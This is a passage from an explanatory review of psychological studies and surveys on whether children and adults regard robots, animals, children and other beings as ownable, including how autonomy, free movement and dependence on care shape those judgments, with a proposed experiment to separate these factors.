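| It is like getting a dog for a day and then selling it | No | No, people own dogs |
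| The aliens do not really own Robovie | No | No, a rightful owner could still sell it |
| The aliens found it and nobody else was there to own it | Yes | No |
| The sale hurts nobody with real feelings | Yes | No |
| Robovie has no will, emotions or mind of its own | Yes | No |

At least one child said that the aliens do not really own Robovie. The question that prompted this answer is not reported, but it was most likely the one about the sale. If so, at least one child objected because the sellers did not own the robot. Another child considered the same point and decided that the aliens "technically" owned Robovie because nobody else had claimed it. Some of the 63% who objected to the sale may therefore have accepted that a robot can be property, as the wording of the story had already suggested.

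Kahn and colleagues put the complaint about title under "ownership protection", a category for reasons that Robovie is not or cannot be owned, along with the comparisons with slavery. But "these aliens don't own him" and "nobody may own him" are different claims, and a count of the whole category would combine them. Their manual has a stricter rule for damage. If a child objected to breaking Robovie and it was unclear whether the harm was to the robot or to its owner, the researchers left the reason uncoded.

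Shen's results suggest that children often gave reasons centred on people. Sixty of the 120 children did not meet the strict test for objecting morally, for Momo's own sake, to hitting it. Of these, 36 still rated hitting it 5 or higher on a nine-point scale where 9 meant "not all right to hit". All 36 cited people's welfare, and 78% of them cited people's material welfare, such as the cost of damage.

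Children also used the comparison with slavery both for and against ownership. One child condemned slavery and, when the interviewer asked, said this held even for a robot. Another said that Robovie was "like your personal slave" because a person could probably make it do anything, and the researchers classed this as a reason to allow ownership. The second child may have been using "slave" for any machine that obeys, much as engineers once spoke of master and slave devices, so the word alone doesn't show that a child thought owning the robot was wrong.

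The objections based on attachment and on the dog apply more closely to a companion robot whose owner wants to move to a smaller flat. Both children apparently thought that the aliens, having taken Robovie in, should not get rid of it just because they had tired of it. Someone can hold this view and still accept that Robovie needs a keeper. Its ties to that keeper are then a reason not to sell it, but they don't settle whether the keeper is an owner or a guardian.

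### Owning a robot as parents "own" a child

For the direct question about owning, Kahn and colleagues used an in-between category that covered answers comparing Robovie's owner to a parent, but the manual doesn't quote any of these answers. The children may have meant that parents look after their children, make decisions for them, or literally own them.

If the children who gave the parental answer meant care and authority, they were describing something like guardianship, and they should have said that nobody can sell Robovie. The in-between option for the selling question does not mention parents. Because the coding sheet records the two answers separately, Kahn and colleagues could have checked whether these children also rejected a sale, but they do not report doing so.

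The manual does print one reply to the ownership question, among the reasons for ownership protection. Asked whether a person can own Robovie, a child answered "well no but also yes". The child then described how they had just treated the robot: "You didn't really take them as your slave but most likely a friend." Friends have no authority over each other, so this is not guardianship either. The child seems to accept that Robovie could belong to someone, as long as that person doesn't treat it as a slave.

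The card-sorting question, which asked what Robovie was most like when it came to owning, may not have settled what kind of ownership children had in mind either. A child who ranked the human first might have meant that nobody can own Robovie, or that people "own" it only as they do their children. But some children who did so may have been thinking of Robovie's owner. The manual gives the example of a child who picks the human because "a human can own Robovie", and coders were to record the order anyway.

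## Experiments on decision-making, creation and harm

Every child in the closet study saw Robovie appear to make choices, so the study cannot show how they would have judged a robot that didn't. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman made that comparison with adults in experiments published in 2016. Participants were less likely to think a buyer owned a being if the being made its own decisions. But its ability to decide made no difference to whether participants found it acceptable to pay for the being and keep it.

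### Buying or making a being that decides for itself

Starmans and Friedman recruited American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The participants read vignettes in which someone paid for a being or created one. The being was a human, an alien, a robot or a human-like biological creation, and the vignettes described it as either autonomous or not.

Starmans and Friedman explain in *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* (2023) that an "autonomous" man could make decisions for himself and choose whether to act on his own desires or follow other people's instructions. Others also typically held him responsible for what he did. The ability to decide and refuse is decision-making autonomy, but responsibility depends partly on how other people treat him. Readers who learn that a robot is held responsible for its actions might therefore infer that its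 society already treats it as something other than property. Because the description combines these features, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Other mental abilities had no detectable effect on judgments of ownership. Starmans and Friedman list sophisticated intelligence, a wide range of emotions and the ability to use language. Starmans (2023), in *Autonomy, the moral circle, and the limits of ownership*, also mentions reflection and self-awareness. This is awkward for anyone who expects people to stop seeing companion robots as property once the robots talk well and seem to have feelings. Fluent speech and displays of emotion are much of what a companion robot offers its buyer, and in these vignettes neither made a being seem less owned.

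A vignette can state that a being has emotions but makes no decisions. People who meet a real machine have to work out what it can do, and may take one ability as a sign of another. Pauketat and Manoli (2025) write in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that popular narratives about AI confuse autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. They suggest that programs which carry out tasks alone make people think of autonomy, while companions that recognise and express emotions make them think of sentience. If so, the owner of a companion robot may think a lot about its feelings and little about whether it can refuse an instruction, although refusal is closer to what affected judgments of ownership.

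The effect of autonomy did not depend on whether the being was a human, an alien, a robot or the human-like biological creation. Participants were also less likely to say that someone owned a human than that someone owned any other kind of being. Having a biological body was apparently not enough for this extra protection, since the human-like creation had one too. For a companion robot, this means that making decisions would still affect whether people see it as owned, but it would lack the extra protection they give to humans.

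These results could be consistent with the finding that few children said nobody could own Robovie. Making its own decisions could reduce the number of people who see a robot as property, even if most still do. The adults also read a plain statement of what the being could do, whereas the children had to judge from what Robovie said and did.

### Whether the buyer owns it and whether the purchase is acceptable

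Starmans and Friedman found that describing someone as lacking autonomy changed judgments of whether he was owned, but not of how moral or immoral it was to try to own him. If people thought that autonomous beings have a right not to be owned, we would expect them to be more critical of someone who buys and keeps one. The effect on ownership judgments is therefore limited evidence that people believe in such a right.

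A buyer can do nothing wrong and still not own what she paid for. If she buys a stolen painting from a respectable gallery, for example, it still belongs to the person it was stolen from. Participants may have thought, similarly, that the buyer of the autonomous robot paid for it but could not acquire it, because it runs its own life. They could believe this and still find keeping the robot no more objectionable than keeping an obedient one.

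Conversely, someone can think that a slaveholder owns another person, in the sense that the person is legally property and everyone nearby regards them as such, and also think that the arrangement is monstrous. A reader who takes "owned" to describe the facts of the story might therefore say that a human without autonomy is owned and still condemn the purchase. Both combinations of answers are coherent, so we cannot infer a moral verdict from a judgment about ownership.

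People's views on harming an AI seem to depend on different features from their views on owning one. A conjoint experiment asked 1,163 people to judge descriptions of AIs in which eleven features varied at once, including body, language and degree of autonomy, so that researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. A human-like body and prosocial abilities, such as expressing and recognising emotion, cooperating and making moral judgments, had the largest effects on how wrong people thought it was to harm the AI. In the vignettes, emotion had made no detectable difference to ownership. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits Reinecke and colleagues' finding that adults credited a robot with some planning and self-control but thought it suffered little. Someone might accept that a companion robot is hard to own because it makes its own choices, and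 still not care much what happens to it.

### A man who sells himself

If people reject the ownership of autonomous beings because they respect a being's control over itself, they should react differently when the being agrees to the sale. Starmans and Friedman tested this in their fourth experiment, using scenarios in which a man sold himself, his child or an unrelated man. Participants agreed that the buyer owned the man who had sold himself, but denied that the buyer owned the unrelated man. Their answers about the child fell between the two, which Starmans and Friedman take to mean that adults were unsure whether a father could legitimately sell his son.

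The result is hard to explain if people simply apply a rule that nobody can own a human being. It fits the idea that the man owns himself and can therefore transfer himself, as he could a car. But participants may instead have been judging whether the buyer had really gained control, since a man who sells himself willingly will probably do what the buyer tells him, while a stranger sold without his consent will probably leave. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test a case in which a man sells himself, changes his mind the next day and refuses to obey. Participants should still see him as owned if they think he transferred ownership of himself, but not if they are judging whether the buyer has control.

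A companion robot that makes choices can consent to a sale as well as object to one. If its owner is moving to a smaller flat and the robot says it would be happy to live with the buyer, people might be more willing to accept that the buyer owns it. But a manufacturer could program robots to give that answer every time. Most people would probably hesitate to treat this as consent, although one child in the closet study accepted something like it when talking about being programmed to enjoy a maid's work. The man in Starmans and Friedman's experiment had his own reasons for selling himself, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat consent arranged by the seller or maker.

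The comparison between the child and the unrelated man is also weak evidence about the effect of dependence. A child normally relies on his father for food and shelter, but he is also related to his father, is under his authority, and has less say over his own life than an adult does. Any of these differences could have made selling the child seem more valid than selling a stranger.

### Two explanations for why people resist owning persons

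Starmans offers her explanation as an alternative to one by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, Boyer (2022) argues that intuitions such as "this is hers" result from two mental systems working together. One handles competition for resources, which occurs in many species, as when two birds want the same nest site. The other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing food or trading. The systems respond to cues in a situation, so people can judge who owns what without first learning a theory of property.

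Slavery tests this model, because many people once thought humans could be property and now very few do. Boyer argues that if people's idea of ownership came from social norms or from a theory in their heads, abolition would have required a drastic change in that idea. He thinks the idea stayed the same and the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, grew. Defenders of slavery portrayed enslaved people as essentially different from full human beings, and abolitionists persuaded others to include them in it.

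Starmans replies that being inside the moral circle is different from not being property. People asked to rank beings by how much moral concern they deserve place dogs, dolphins, chickens and bees above murderers. Yet people are comfortable with owning dogs and chickens, and they don't usually think anyone could own a murderer. In one poll she cites, about one in three British pet owners said they would choose their pet over their romantic partner, though presumably few of them doubted that they owned the pet.

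Starmans proposes instead that specific mental capacities, above all autonomy, determine whether people think something can be owned. People see an autonomous being as owning itself, and something that already has an owner cannot belong to someone else without a transfer. The proposal resembles a moral theory that goes back to John Locke, but she uses it to explain what people think, which it can do even if the moral theory is false.

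Her examples count strongly against the view that greater concern by itself makes a being harder to own, but less against a more careful version of Boyer's view. People who rank murderers last may be expressing disgust, and may still think that murderers have basic claims against being tortured or sold. A dog can receive more affection than a murderer and still have fewer claims. If the moral circle consists of beings with such claims, murderers are inside it. But Boyer would then need to explain why the claims that come with membership include freedom from ownership for some beings and not for dogs.

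The history of slavery fits both accounts fairly well. Starmans and Friedman point to Aristotle, who held that some people are natural slaves incapable of governing themselves, and to plantation owners in the American South, who called enslaved people "unfit for freedom". These claims deny people's autonomy, but they also exclude people from the moral circle, so the propaganda could have worked in either way. Starmans agrees with Boyer that the idea of ownership need not have changed, and thinks that people came to recognise that the enslaved had the same capacity for autonomy as they did.

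One difficulty for her account is that slaveholders knew enslaved people could make decisions and refuse orders. The Code Noir set punishments for running away, which would make no sense for beings unable to choose. Slaveholders could admit that a person made choices and still claim that they made them too badly to be free. To cover this case, the autonomy account has to use "autonomy" to mean something closer to being fit to run one's own life, and the vignettes did not separate that from the bare ability to choose.

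Infants are another difficulty for the autonomy account, which on its own implies that adults should see them as owned. Starmans responds that modern adults, at least in Western societies, also hold a second principle, that people cannot be owned whatever their capacities, with a few exceptions such as the man who sells himself. This principle would also cover adults who are too ill or disabled to decide for themselves. It fits the finding that participants were less willing to see humans as owned than any other kind of being. Experiments on parents and their children show that young children often apply the principle less firmly.

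If Starmans is right, adults who say that a companion robot may be owned but an infant may not are applying a rule about human beings. That rule does not depend on need, so pointing out that both need care will not show a contradiction. To change their minds, someone would have to give them a reason to extend the rule to robots or to doubt it.

### Ownership and the owner's powers

In the vignettes, autonomy changed judgments of ownership without changing moral judgments. With ordinary objects, people's views about ownership seem more closely linked to their views about what an owner may do. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, a 2024 article in *Psychological Science*, describes experiments with simple events that might transfer an object to a new owner. The 120 American adults in the first experiment agreed about some events and sharply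 disagreed about others. Another 120 people overestimated how much agreement there was. In another experiment, 130 people's judgments of who owned the object predicted whether they found it acceptable to use, alter, control or destroy it.

As the closet study suggested, asking who owns a robot may be a poor substitute for asking about the separate powers that ownership includes. A person who says that nobody owns a companion robot might still let the woman who built it decide where it lives, or even sell it. Researchers would have to ask about each power separately to find out. People also disagreed sharply over simple objects, so an average answer about robots could hide two groups with opposite views.

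### A machine that decides for itself but needs someone to charge it

Suppose the companion robot can refuse instructions and has told its owner that it doesn't want to go to the buyer, but it can't get onto its charger without help. On Starmans's account, people should be less inclined to say that someone owns this robot than one that simply obeys. Its need for help with charging should make no difference, because the robot can still make its own decisions, as can the patient on the ventilator.

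People might not make this distinction so clearly. Whoever charges the robot can stop it from making choices by refusing to charge it. If people think of autonomy as freedom from someone else's control, the robot's dependence would make it seem less autonomous, and so more like something owned. Starmans's account could fit such a result only if autonomy meant more than the ability to decide and refuse. The self-sale experiment also left open whether people were responding to the man's right to decide or to the buyer's control over him.

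Boyer's account makes a less definite prediction. The robot's refusal will count only if it leads people to include the robot in the moral circle. Dependence could make them more or less likely to do so, since a robot that asks for help with its charger might arouse pity or might remind people that it is an appliance. The two systems in his model add further possibilities. If two people want the robot, the one who has kept it running for years might have a stronger claim, because she has possessed it and put work into it. But if people come to see the robot as a partner in an exchange, giving company in return for electricity, they might stop treating it as something to compete over.

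The experiments described here don't show which of these predictions is correct. The capacities that Starmans and Friedman list are all mental or social. They don't include feeding or charging oneself, or moving about, so the experiments provide no direct evidence on physical dependence. It would be a mistake to cite them as showing that a robot seems ownable because it needs its owner.

A direct test would need at least four versions of the same story. The robot could refuse instructions in two of them but not in the other two, and in each pair one robot would charge itself and the other would need help. Another pair could differ in whether the robot has wheels. The buyer should not always be the person who charges the robot, because participants might then say she owns it to reward her for her care. A neighbour could do the charging in half of the stories. Participants should also say separately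 whether the buyer owns the robot, whether she may sell it and whether selling it would be wrong, since experiments so far have found that answers to such questions can differ.

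## Experiments on movement, confinement and being looked after

Children are more likely to think that someone owns an animal if it cannot leave that person's yard. Psychologists have shown this quite directly, but they have tested the effect of needing care only indirectly, by asking about parents and children or by having robots ask for help. We therefore know more about how free movement affects judgments of ownership than about how self-maintenance does, and a companion robot may have one ability without the other.

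### Animals that can leave and animals that cannot

In *Control it and it is yours* (2020), Julia Espinosa and Christina Starmans asked children aged 5 to 8 about animals in other people's yards. Cognition Today's *Kids reason that Caged Animals are Owned but Free ones aren’t* describes their three experiments. In the first, 94 children saw pictures of a man or woman in a back yard with a familiar wild animal, such as a bear, a deer or an owl, that was either caged or free. Children of all ages thought the free animals were far less owned than the caged ones. The 7- and 8-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to see either kind as owned, perhaps because they knew more about how such animals live.

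In the second experiment, with 100 children, the researchers replaced the homeowner with a green alien and the familiar animals with invented ones, so that the children could not rely on what they knew about bears. The cage had the same effect. But the children may have learned from films and circuses that caged animals have owners, and so treated the cage simply as a sign of ownership. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore showed 81 children a yard with a tall fence and told them whether the animal could get out by jumping or flying. Most thought an animal that could escape was far less owned.

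The fence experiment is the closest to the companion robot case, because the animal's own body determined whether it could leave. The fence was the same for an animal that could fly away and one that could not, just as two robots may live in the same flat when only one has wheels. Children do seem to infer that someone owns an animal from the fact that it can't leave, so the inference has some basis in how people think. But Espinosa and Starmans asked whether someone owned the animal, and a child could say yes without thinking that anyone should own it.

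The children may also have been working out how the animal got there. In the warm-up to the first experiment, they saw a ball or a frisbee in the yard, and denied that the homeowner owned it if they were told it had landed there by accident. An animal that can fly could have come into the yard by itself, but one that cannot get over a tall fence probably did not, so a child might conclude that the homeowner had brought it. The researchers could check this by telling children that the homeowner had brought both animals. If children then judged the two animals alike, a robot's lack of wheels should have little effect on whether people see it as owned, since they already know that someone bought it and took it home.

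These experiments do not isolate the need for care. A caged bear needs someone to feed it and a free bear finds its own food, so the cage affected whether the bear could feed itself as well as whether it could move freely. Children would have given the same answers whether they were thinking about food or escape.

Confinement also seems to affect whether young children think a person can *be* an owner. Starmans and Friedman cite research in which 5- and 6-year-olds judged that people who are asleep, in a coma or tied up no longer own things. Someone who is tied up can still make decisions and refuse instructions, but can't act on those decisions. If children reason about robots the same way, they may give little weight to a robot's refusal to be sold when the robot can't move. Adults have a broader idea of who can be an owner, so we can't assume they would agree.

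### Why young children say that parents own them

Most adults say that nobody owns a child, but most young children say that parents do. Starmans and Friedman found this in three experiments with 206 children aged 4 to 7. In the first, 104 children helped a puppet find out what people own. They saw pictures of 16 living beings, and for each one the experimenter asked whether anyone owned it. The experimenter avoided the word "belong", because a child can belong to a family without anyone owning her.

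The children said yes in 88% of their answers about domestic animals, 69% of those about human children, 48% of those about human adults (no different from chance) and 34% of those about wild animals. When 101 American adults answered the same questions online, they said yes for 96% of the domestic animals, 35% of the human children, 11% of the human adults and 9% of the wild animals. Most of these participants denied that anyone owned a child, but they were still more willing to say that someone owned a child than that someone owned an adult.

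Some of these answers may reflect what children have seen. Most dogs they meet have owners and most giraffes don't, and the question was whether anyone owns the animal, not whether anyone could. But this doesn't explain their answers about human children, since the adults around them mostly deny that anyone owns a child. Some parents who were watching were surprised and told the experimenter they had never taught their children any such thing.

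The domestic animals were a cat, a dog, a goldfish and a hamster, which depend on people to different degrees. A goldfish cannot leave its bowl or find food elsewhere, whereas many cats roam the neighbourhood and catch mice. Starmans and Friedman class all four as low in autonomy, so comparing them with wild animals cannot show whether children were responding to tameness, confinement or the need for care.

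The other two experiments help more to explain why children think their parents own them. In one, 62 children judged pairs of people, each described either as a parent and child or as a teacher and student. For each pair, they said whether the adult owned the child and whether the child owned the adult. In the other, 40 children aged 5 to 7 heard about a mother and her son. Half heard that he lived with her and that she made decisions for him. The other half heard that he lived alone in the house next door and made all his own decisions.

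| Comparison | Share of "yes" answers | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent owns child; teacher owns student | 86%; 28% | Family, home, and who provides most of the care | An adult has authority over a child |
| Parent owns child; child owns parent | 86%; 34% | Who looks after whom, and who obeys whom | Family and home |
| Mother owns son who lives with her; mother owns son who runs his own life | 89%; 52% | Home, obedience and, presumably, who looks after the son | Family |

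Having to obey an adult is evidently not enough to make a child seem owned, since students have to obey their teachers. Starmans and Friedman suggest that children may see parents as having the final say. They also note that ownership is usually exclusive, so a child who thinks that her parents own her has a reason to deny that her teacher does. If exclusivity explains the low figure for teachers, we can learn little about authority from it.

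Family membership alone doesn't explain the answers either. Parent and child are equally members of each other's family, but only about a third of the answers had the child owning the parent. This is also evidence against confusion over the word "my", because children say "my mother" just as parents say "my daughter". The boy next door is still his mother's son, but far fewer children said that she owned him.

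Two other explanations may account for part of the pattern. Preschoolers usually think things belong to whoever made them, and they may think parents own their children for the same reason. That could be why about half of the children still said the mother owned the independent boy, but it cannot explain why they said so less often about him than about the boy at home. Children also tend to think people own what is on their land, and the independent boy had moved off his mother's land. But children don't think they own the parents they live with, or that homeowners own animals that are free to leave. Starmans and Friedman conclude that ideas about territory must work together with ideas about autonomy.

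They regard the independent boy as the most direct evidence that children judge ownership by whether someone can make his own decisions. That is a reasonable reading, but a boy who lives alone presumably also cooks his own meals and puts himself to bed, and he can come and go as he likes. Any of these differences could have made him seem less owned, so the result could reflect self-maintenance just as easily as decision-making. The sample was also small, with about 20 children in each group, so the gap between 89% and 52% amounts to seven or eight children.

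Researchers could vary care and authority separately. The boy could make all his own decisions while his mother still fed and housed him, or he could support himself but do everything she told him. A similar test could use teachers at a boarding school. If being looked after makes a child seem owned, children should say more often that a teacher owns her students when she also feeds and houses them.

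It is also unclear what the children meant by "own". They may have meant that parents are something like owners of their children, without thinking that parents could do anything with a child that they could do with a bicycle. Starmans and Friedman suggest asking what follows from the ownership, for example whether parents' rights over their children are like owners' rights over their pets. Their experiments included no questions about selling, and a 5-year-old could think that her mother owns her but be horrified at the idea of her mother selling her. In Shen's study with the robot Momo, every child who answered said that it was not all right to own and sell a human. Those children were older and heard a moral question, so the two results need not conflict.

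Young children's tendency to say yes is another reason for caution. In the experiment with parents and teachers, the researchers excluded 21 of the 83 children tested for saying yes to every warm-up question, including whether someone owned a neighbourhood. The main pattern was the same when these children were included.

### Robots that move by themselves

The evidence on movement in robots concerns how well people think robots should be treated, which is a separate question from whether people may own them. As we have already seen, children can think it wrong to hit a pet but fine to own one. Chernyak and Gary (2014), in *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior*, compared a robot dog that seemed to move by itself with one that moved by remote control. Children showed more moral regard for the dog that seemed to move by itself and treated it more kindly.

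Both dogs could move, but they differed in who appeared to be directing them, so the comparison doesn't separate free movement from decision-making. A dog that walks across the room on its own looks as if it has decided to go there, and the children may have been responding to that apparent decision. To test movement alone, researchers would need a robot that makes choices but has to be carried, such as one that asks to go to the window.

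A later study with younger children found a much smaller effect. Macko (2024), in *A New Frontier of Responsibility*, showed 48 children aged 3 and 5 a video of a robot puppy that either seemed to act by itself or was controlled by its owner with a handheld remote. In a second video, the puppy bit the person playing with it. Whether the puppy seemed to act by itself made very little difference to the mental and moral traits that children attributed to robot dogs or to whom they blamed for the bite. The trait questions were about robot dogs in general, which may have hidden an effect on how children saw this particular one. The study also used video rather than a live robot and had only about 24 children in each group.

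The psychologist Teresa Flanagan and colleagues at Duke University asked children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. According to Neuroscience News, the children thought Alexa had more human-like thoughts and emotions, even though only the Roomba could move. They did not think either machine deserved to be yelled at or harmed, though this feeling weakened with age. A machine therefore doesn't have to move by itself to receive some moral concern, and speech may do more than movement to suggest a mind. But the two machines differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much movement contributed.

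### Robots that need help

A companion robot that cannot charge itself has to rely on someone, and several researchers have studied how people respond to robots in need. In *Can You Help Me?* (2026), Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues had 100 children aged 6 to 10 play a game with a small robot that used a language model to talk. The child and the robot took turns looking for gold under squares on a tablet. Four times during the game, the robot announced either that its camera had disconnected or that it didn't know what to do. It asked half the children for help and told the other half it would make its own choice. In each half, the robot reported the problem neutrally to some children and told others it felt scared or stressed.

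Children trusted the robot more if it asked for help. They also felt closer to an emotional robot that asked for help than to an emotional robot that didn't. This suggests that depending on a child can help a robot form a bond with her, at least during a single session. But all the robots had the same faults and differed only in how they responded to them. The robots that didn't ask for help also made their own decisions, so the study varied decision-making as well as reliance on the child.

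It is hard to know how such a bond would affect judgments of ownership. A child who has helped a robot may see it as a friend and so think that nobody should sell it, or she may just as easily come to see it as hers. Flanagan and colleagues measured trust, closeness and social support, none of which distinguishes between these attitudes.

The same ambiguity affects research on Aibo, Sony's robot dog. In *Designing Man's New Best Friend*, researchers introduced Aibo to 29 participants either as a puppy that still had to develop or simply as a robot. Those who met it as a puppy praised it more and used its name more often. Puppies need looking after, but people also routinely buy them, so this introduction may have both encouraged care and made ownership seem natural. The researchers also varied whether Aibo had fur, so each of the four groups had only about seven people.

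Willingness to help may be even weaker evidence of how very young children see a robot. *Young Children’s Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* describes an experiment that varied whether a humanoid robot seemed to act by itself and whether it was friendly. As the title indicates, the children were not very selective about helping. If they help almost anything that seems to need it, their help is poor evidence that they think the robot matters for its own sake, and no evidence of whether they think it has an owner.

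### An experiment that would separate the capacities

The four-version test suggested earlier would separate decision-making from self-maintenance. Researchers could add free movement by describing the same companion robot in eight ways, one for each combination of the three capacities.

Each participant would read one story, in which a woman buys a robot to keep her company. Three sentences would vary:

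- The robot decides what to do and sometimes refuses instructions, or it does whatever people tell it.
- It goes about the house and the town unaccompanied, or it stays where someone puts it.
- It charges and repairs itself, or it would stop working within a day if a neighbour did not charge it.

Some combinations of traits need careful description. A robot that stays put can still maintain itself if it has a solar panel and sits by a window. A robot that makes no choices cannot have free movement in the full sense, which includes going where one chooses, but it could still wander on a built-in routine with nobody steering or confining it. The story should describe it that way, because readers would otherwise take its movement as a sign that it makes decisions.

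Participants would then say whether they agree with two statements, "She owns the robot" and "It would be all right for her to sell the robot". They should also rate how far the robot makes its own decisions, since Starmans and Friedman recommend measuring perceived autonomy directly. These ratings would show whether people think a robot that needs charging is less able to decide for itself, even when they are told that it makes all its own decisions.

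The figures in the next table are hypothetical and only illustrate what different explanations predict. The baseline is 70% agreement with each statement when the robot has none of the three capacities. Each cell gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, when the robot gains one capacity, first for owning and then for selling.

| What people go by (hypothetical results) | Robot decides for itself | Robot moves freely | Robot maintains itself |
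|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it makes its own decisions | −30 / −30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Whether it can leave | 0 / 0 | −30 / −30 | 0 / 0 |
| Whether it can look after itself | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −30 / −30 |
| How much control others have over it | −15 / −15 | −15 / −15 | −15 / −15 |
| Whether someone manufactured it | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Whether a sale might leave it without care | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / +20 |

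The top row follows Starmans's view that people see autonomous beings as owning themselves. It assumes that people who doubt the woman owns the robot will also object to her selling it. The earlier experiments with adults give some reason to doubt this, since a being's autonomy affected judgments of ownership but not moral judgments, so the second figure in that cell might be close to zero.

We would expect the pattern in the third row if people infer ownership from dependence. In the last row, dependence instead limits the owner's rights. People agree that the woman owns the robot whatever it can do, but they are less willing to let her sell one that needs care, because the buyer might neglect it. Asking only about ownership would miss this effect.

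If people base their judgments on control, the effects of the capacities may not simply add up as they do in the table. A robot's refusal might matter little to them while the woman can leave it on a shelf with a flat battery, but much more once it can walk out and charge itself. The experiment would have to be large to detect this. By the usual standards, about 325 participants would be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 55% due to one capacity. Detecting a difference of the same size in one capacity's effect, depending on whether the robot has another, would take about four times as many.

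Researchers could ask young children similar questions about people, because children are less firmly attached than adults to the rule that nobody can own a human. Children aged 4 to 7 answered at chance when Starmans and Friedman asked whether anyone owned an adult, so their answers could shift in either direction. Suppose a woman makes all her own decisions but cannot get out of bed, and her sister feeds her. If children go by the need for care, they should say more often that the sister owns this woman than that she owns a healthy one. To separate the need for care from being unable to leave, researchers would also need to ask about a woman who can walk wherever she likes but relies on her sister for every meal.

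## What adults say in surveys and as owners of companions

About 80% of the adults in one international survey thought robots should have access to energy and receive updates, but respondents were much less willing to let robots own property, earn fair wages or vote. Shen saw a similar pattern in children, who gave a robot some claims to protection but almost none to run its own life. Adults may therefore accept duties towards a machine that needs looking after without thinking it should have no owner. The evidence is indirect, however, because the earlier surveys, published between 2020 and 2022, did not include a question about whether a person may own or sell a robot.

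### Eleven rights for future machines

For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,270 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant rated eleven rights that robots or AI programs might one day have, on a five-point scale scored from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support). On average, participants opposed ten of the rights and favoured only protection from cruelty. The table lists the five most relevant rights and what each would mean for an owner.

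| Right | Average score | What it would change for an owner |
|---|---|---|
| To hold assets | −0.98 | Little: the machine could have property and still be someone's property |
| To life | −0.96 | The owner could not destroy it |
| To payment for its work | −0.80 | The owner could not keep everything it earns |
| To choose its occupation | −0.74 | The owner could not decide what work it does |
| Against cruel treatment or punishment | 0.17 | The owner could keep, use and sell it, but not treat it cruelly |

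Scores for the other six rights, which included making contracts, suing and speaking freely, ran from −0.86 to −0.39.

The questions about pay and occupation come closest to freedom from slavery. Lima and colleagues included them because people often compare robots with slaves, who could not choose their work and were not paid. One version of the occupation statement was "No one can coerce AI programs to complete any work". But forced labour is only one of the things an owner can impose, so people's answers to this statement don't show what they think about selling the program.

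Lima and colleagues suggest that participants rejected pay for robots because somebody has already bought the robot and doesn't want to pay more. If so, participants took ownership for granted, and we can't use their answers to show that it is acceptable.

The wording affected support considerably. More participants accepted that nobody may coerce a program to work than accepted that the program should have a *right* to choose its work. They also supported protection from cruelty less when the statement described it as a right. But wording the right to life as "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" reduced support for it. It is therefore hard to predict whether "No one should be able to own a robot" would get more or less support than "Robots should have a right not to be owned". Some people might accept the first and reject the second because they think owning a companion robot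 is bad for people but does not wrong the robot.

Half the participants read about "fully autonomous" robots or programs, and the others read only about "robots" or "AI programs". Adding "fully autonomous" made people slightly more favourable to rights, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is some evidence that decision-making matters to adults, though participants could also have taken the phrase to mean that the machine moves about or runs without help. Lima and colleagues did not describe any machine as needing care.

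The researchers also tested whether information would change people's minds. Participants read a set of cards for about a minute and a half and then answered again. The most effective cards described companies, New Zealand's Whanganui River and other non-human holders of legal rights, and raised the average score by 0.41. Cards about women, enslaved people and children, who have had fewer legal rights than other people, raised it by only 0.13. Neither set moved participants, on average, from opposing a right to supporting it.

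The weak response to the human examples fits Starmans's proposal that adults apply a special rule to human beings. If they do, hearing about children would give them little reason to think differently about robots. But the cards included the fact that children lack some rights and omitted the fact that nobody may own a child even so. A fair test of the argument from infants would have to include the second fact.

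Mechanical Turk workers are not typical Americans, and nearly half of those in this survey described themselves as liberal. Lima and colleagues therefore repeated the survey with 164 people chosen to match the population by age, gender and region. Both groups ranked the rights in a similar order, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

### Owning property and being property

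A right to own property is separate from a right not to be owned, so people who oppose letting robots hold assets may still object to treating robots as assets.

Knowing whether a being can own property doesn't tell us whether anyone can own that being. A newborn can inherit a house, and a company can own one too. Investors can buy and sell the company, but nobody may own the newborn. Dogs and deer own nothing, yet a dog usually has an owner and a deer in a forest generally doesn't.

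People may also support or oppose letting a robot hold assets for reasons unrelated to the robot's freedom. Lima and colleagues included this right because some legal scholars had proposed it as a way to punish robots, which could then pay fines as companies do. Someone might support it so that a delivery robot could compensate a pedestrian it had knocked over. Someone else might oppose it because a robot has no use for money, a reason some of the children gave for not paying Robovie.

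### Energy, repairs and freedom

In April 2020, de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks surveyed 200 Americans about twenty rights for *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2021). Participants answered questions of the form "Robots should have the right to…" on a seven-point scale. In May 2021, the researchers put the same questions to people in Europe and Asia, and they published the results for all 439 participants in a longer article with the same title (2022).

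The rights fell into two groups, and a person who favoured one right tended to favour the others in its group. The first group included voting, owning property, fair wages, making its own decisions and not being permanently shut down. The second included energy, updates and maintenance, developing new abilities, processing data and not being abused. In the American sample, the average rating was 3.43 out of 7 for the first group and 5.11 for the second. The figure of about 80% comes from the combined sample and covers energy, updates, data processing and protection from abuse.

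These answers are among the few from adults that bear on physical dependence. Most participants thought a robot should have access to electricity, which someone must provide if the robot can't charge itself. If they meant that the robot has a claim to care, they were accepting one part of guardianship, though an owner can also have a duty to provide care.

But the participants may not have been thinking about the robot's interests. The researchers acknowledge that some may have read "access to energy" as a description of what a robot needs to function. A car has a "right" to petrol in the same sense. They also suggest that people grouped protection from abuse with maintenance because they saw abuse as damage to somebody else's property. A participant who reasoned that way would have supported a robot's right while assuming that the robot had an owner.

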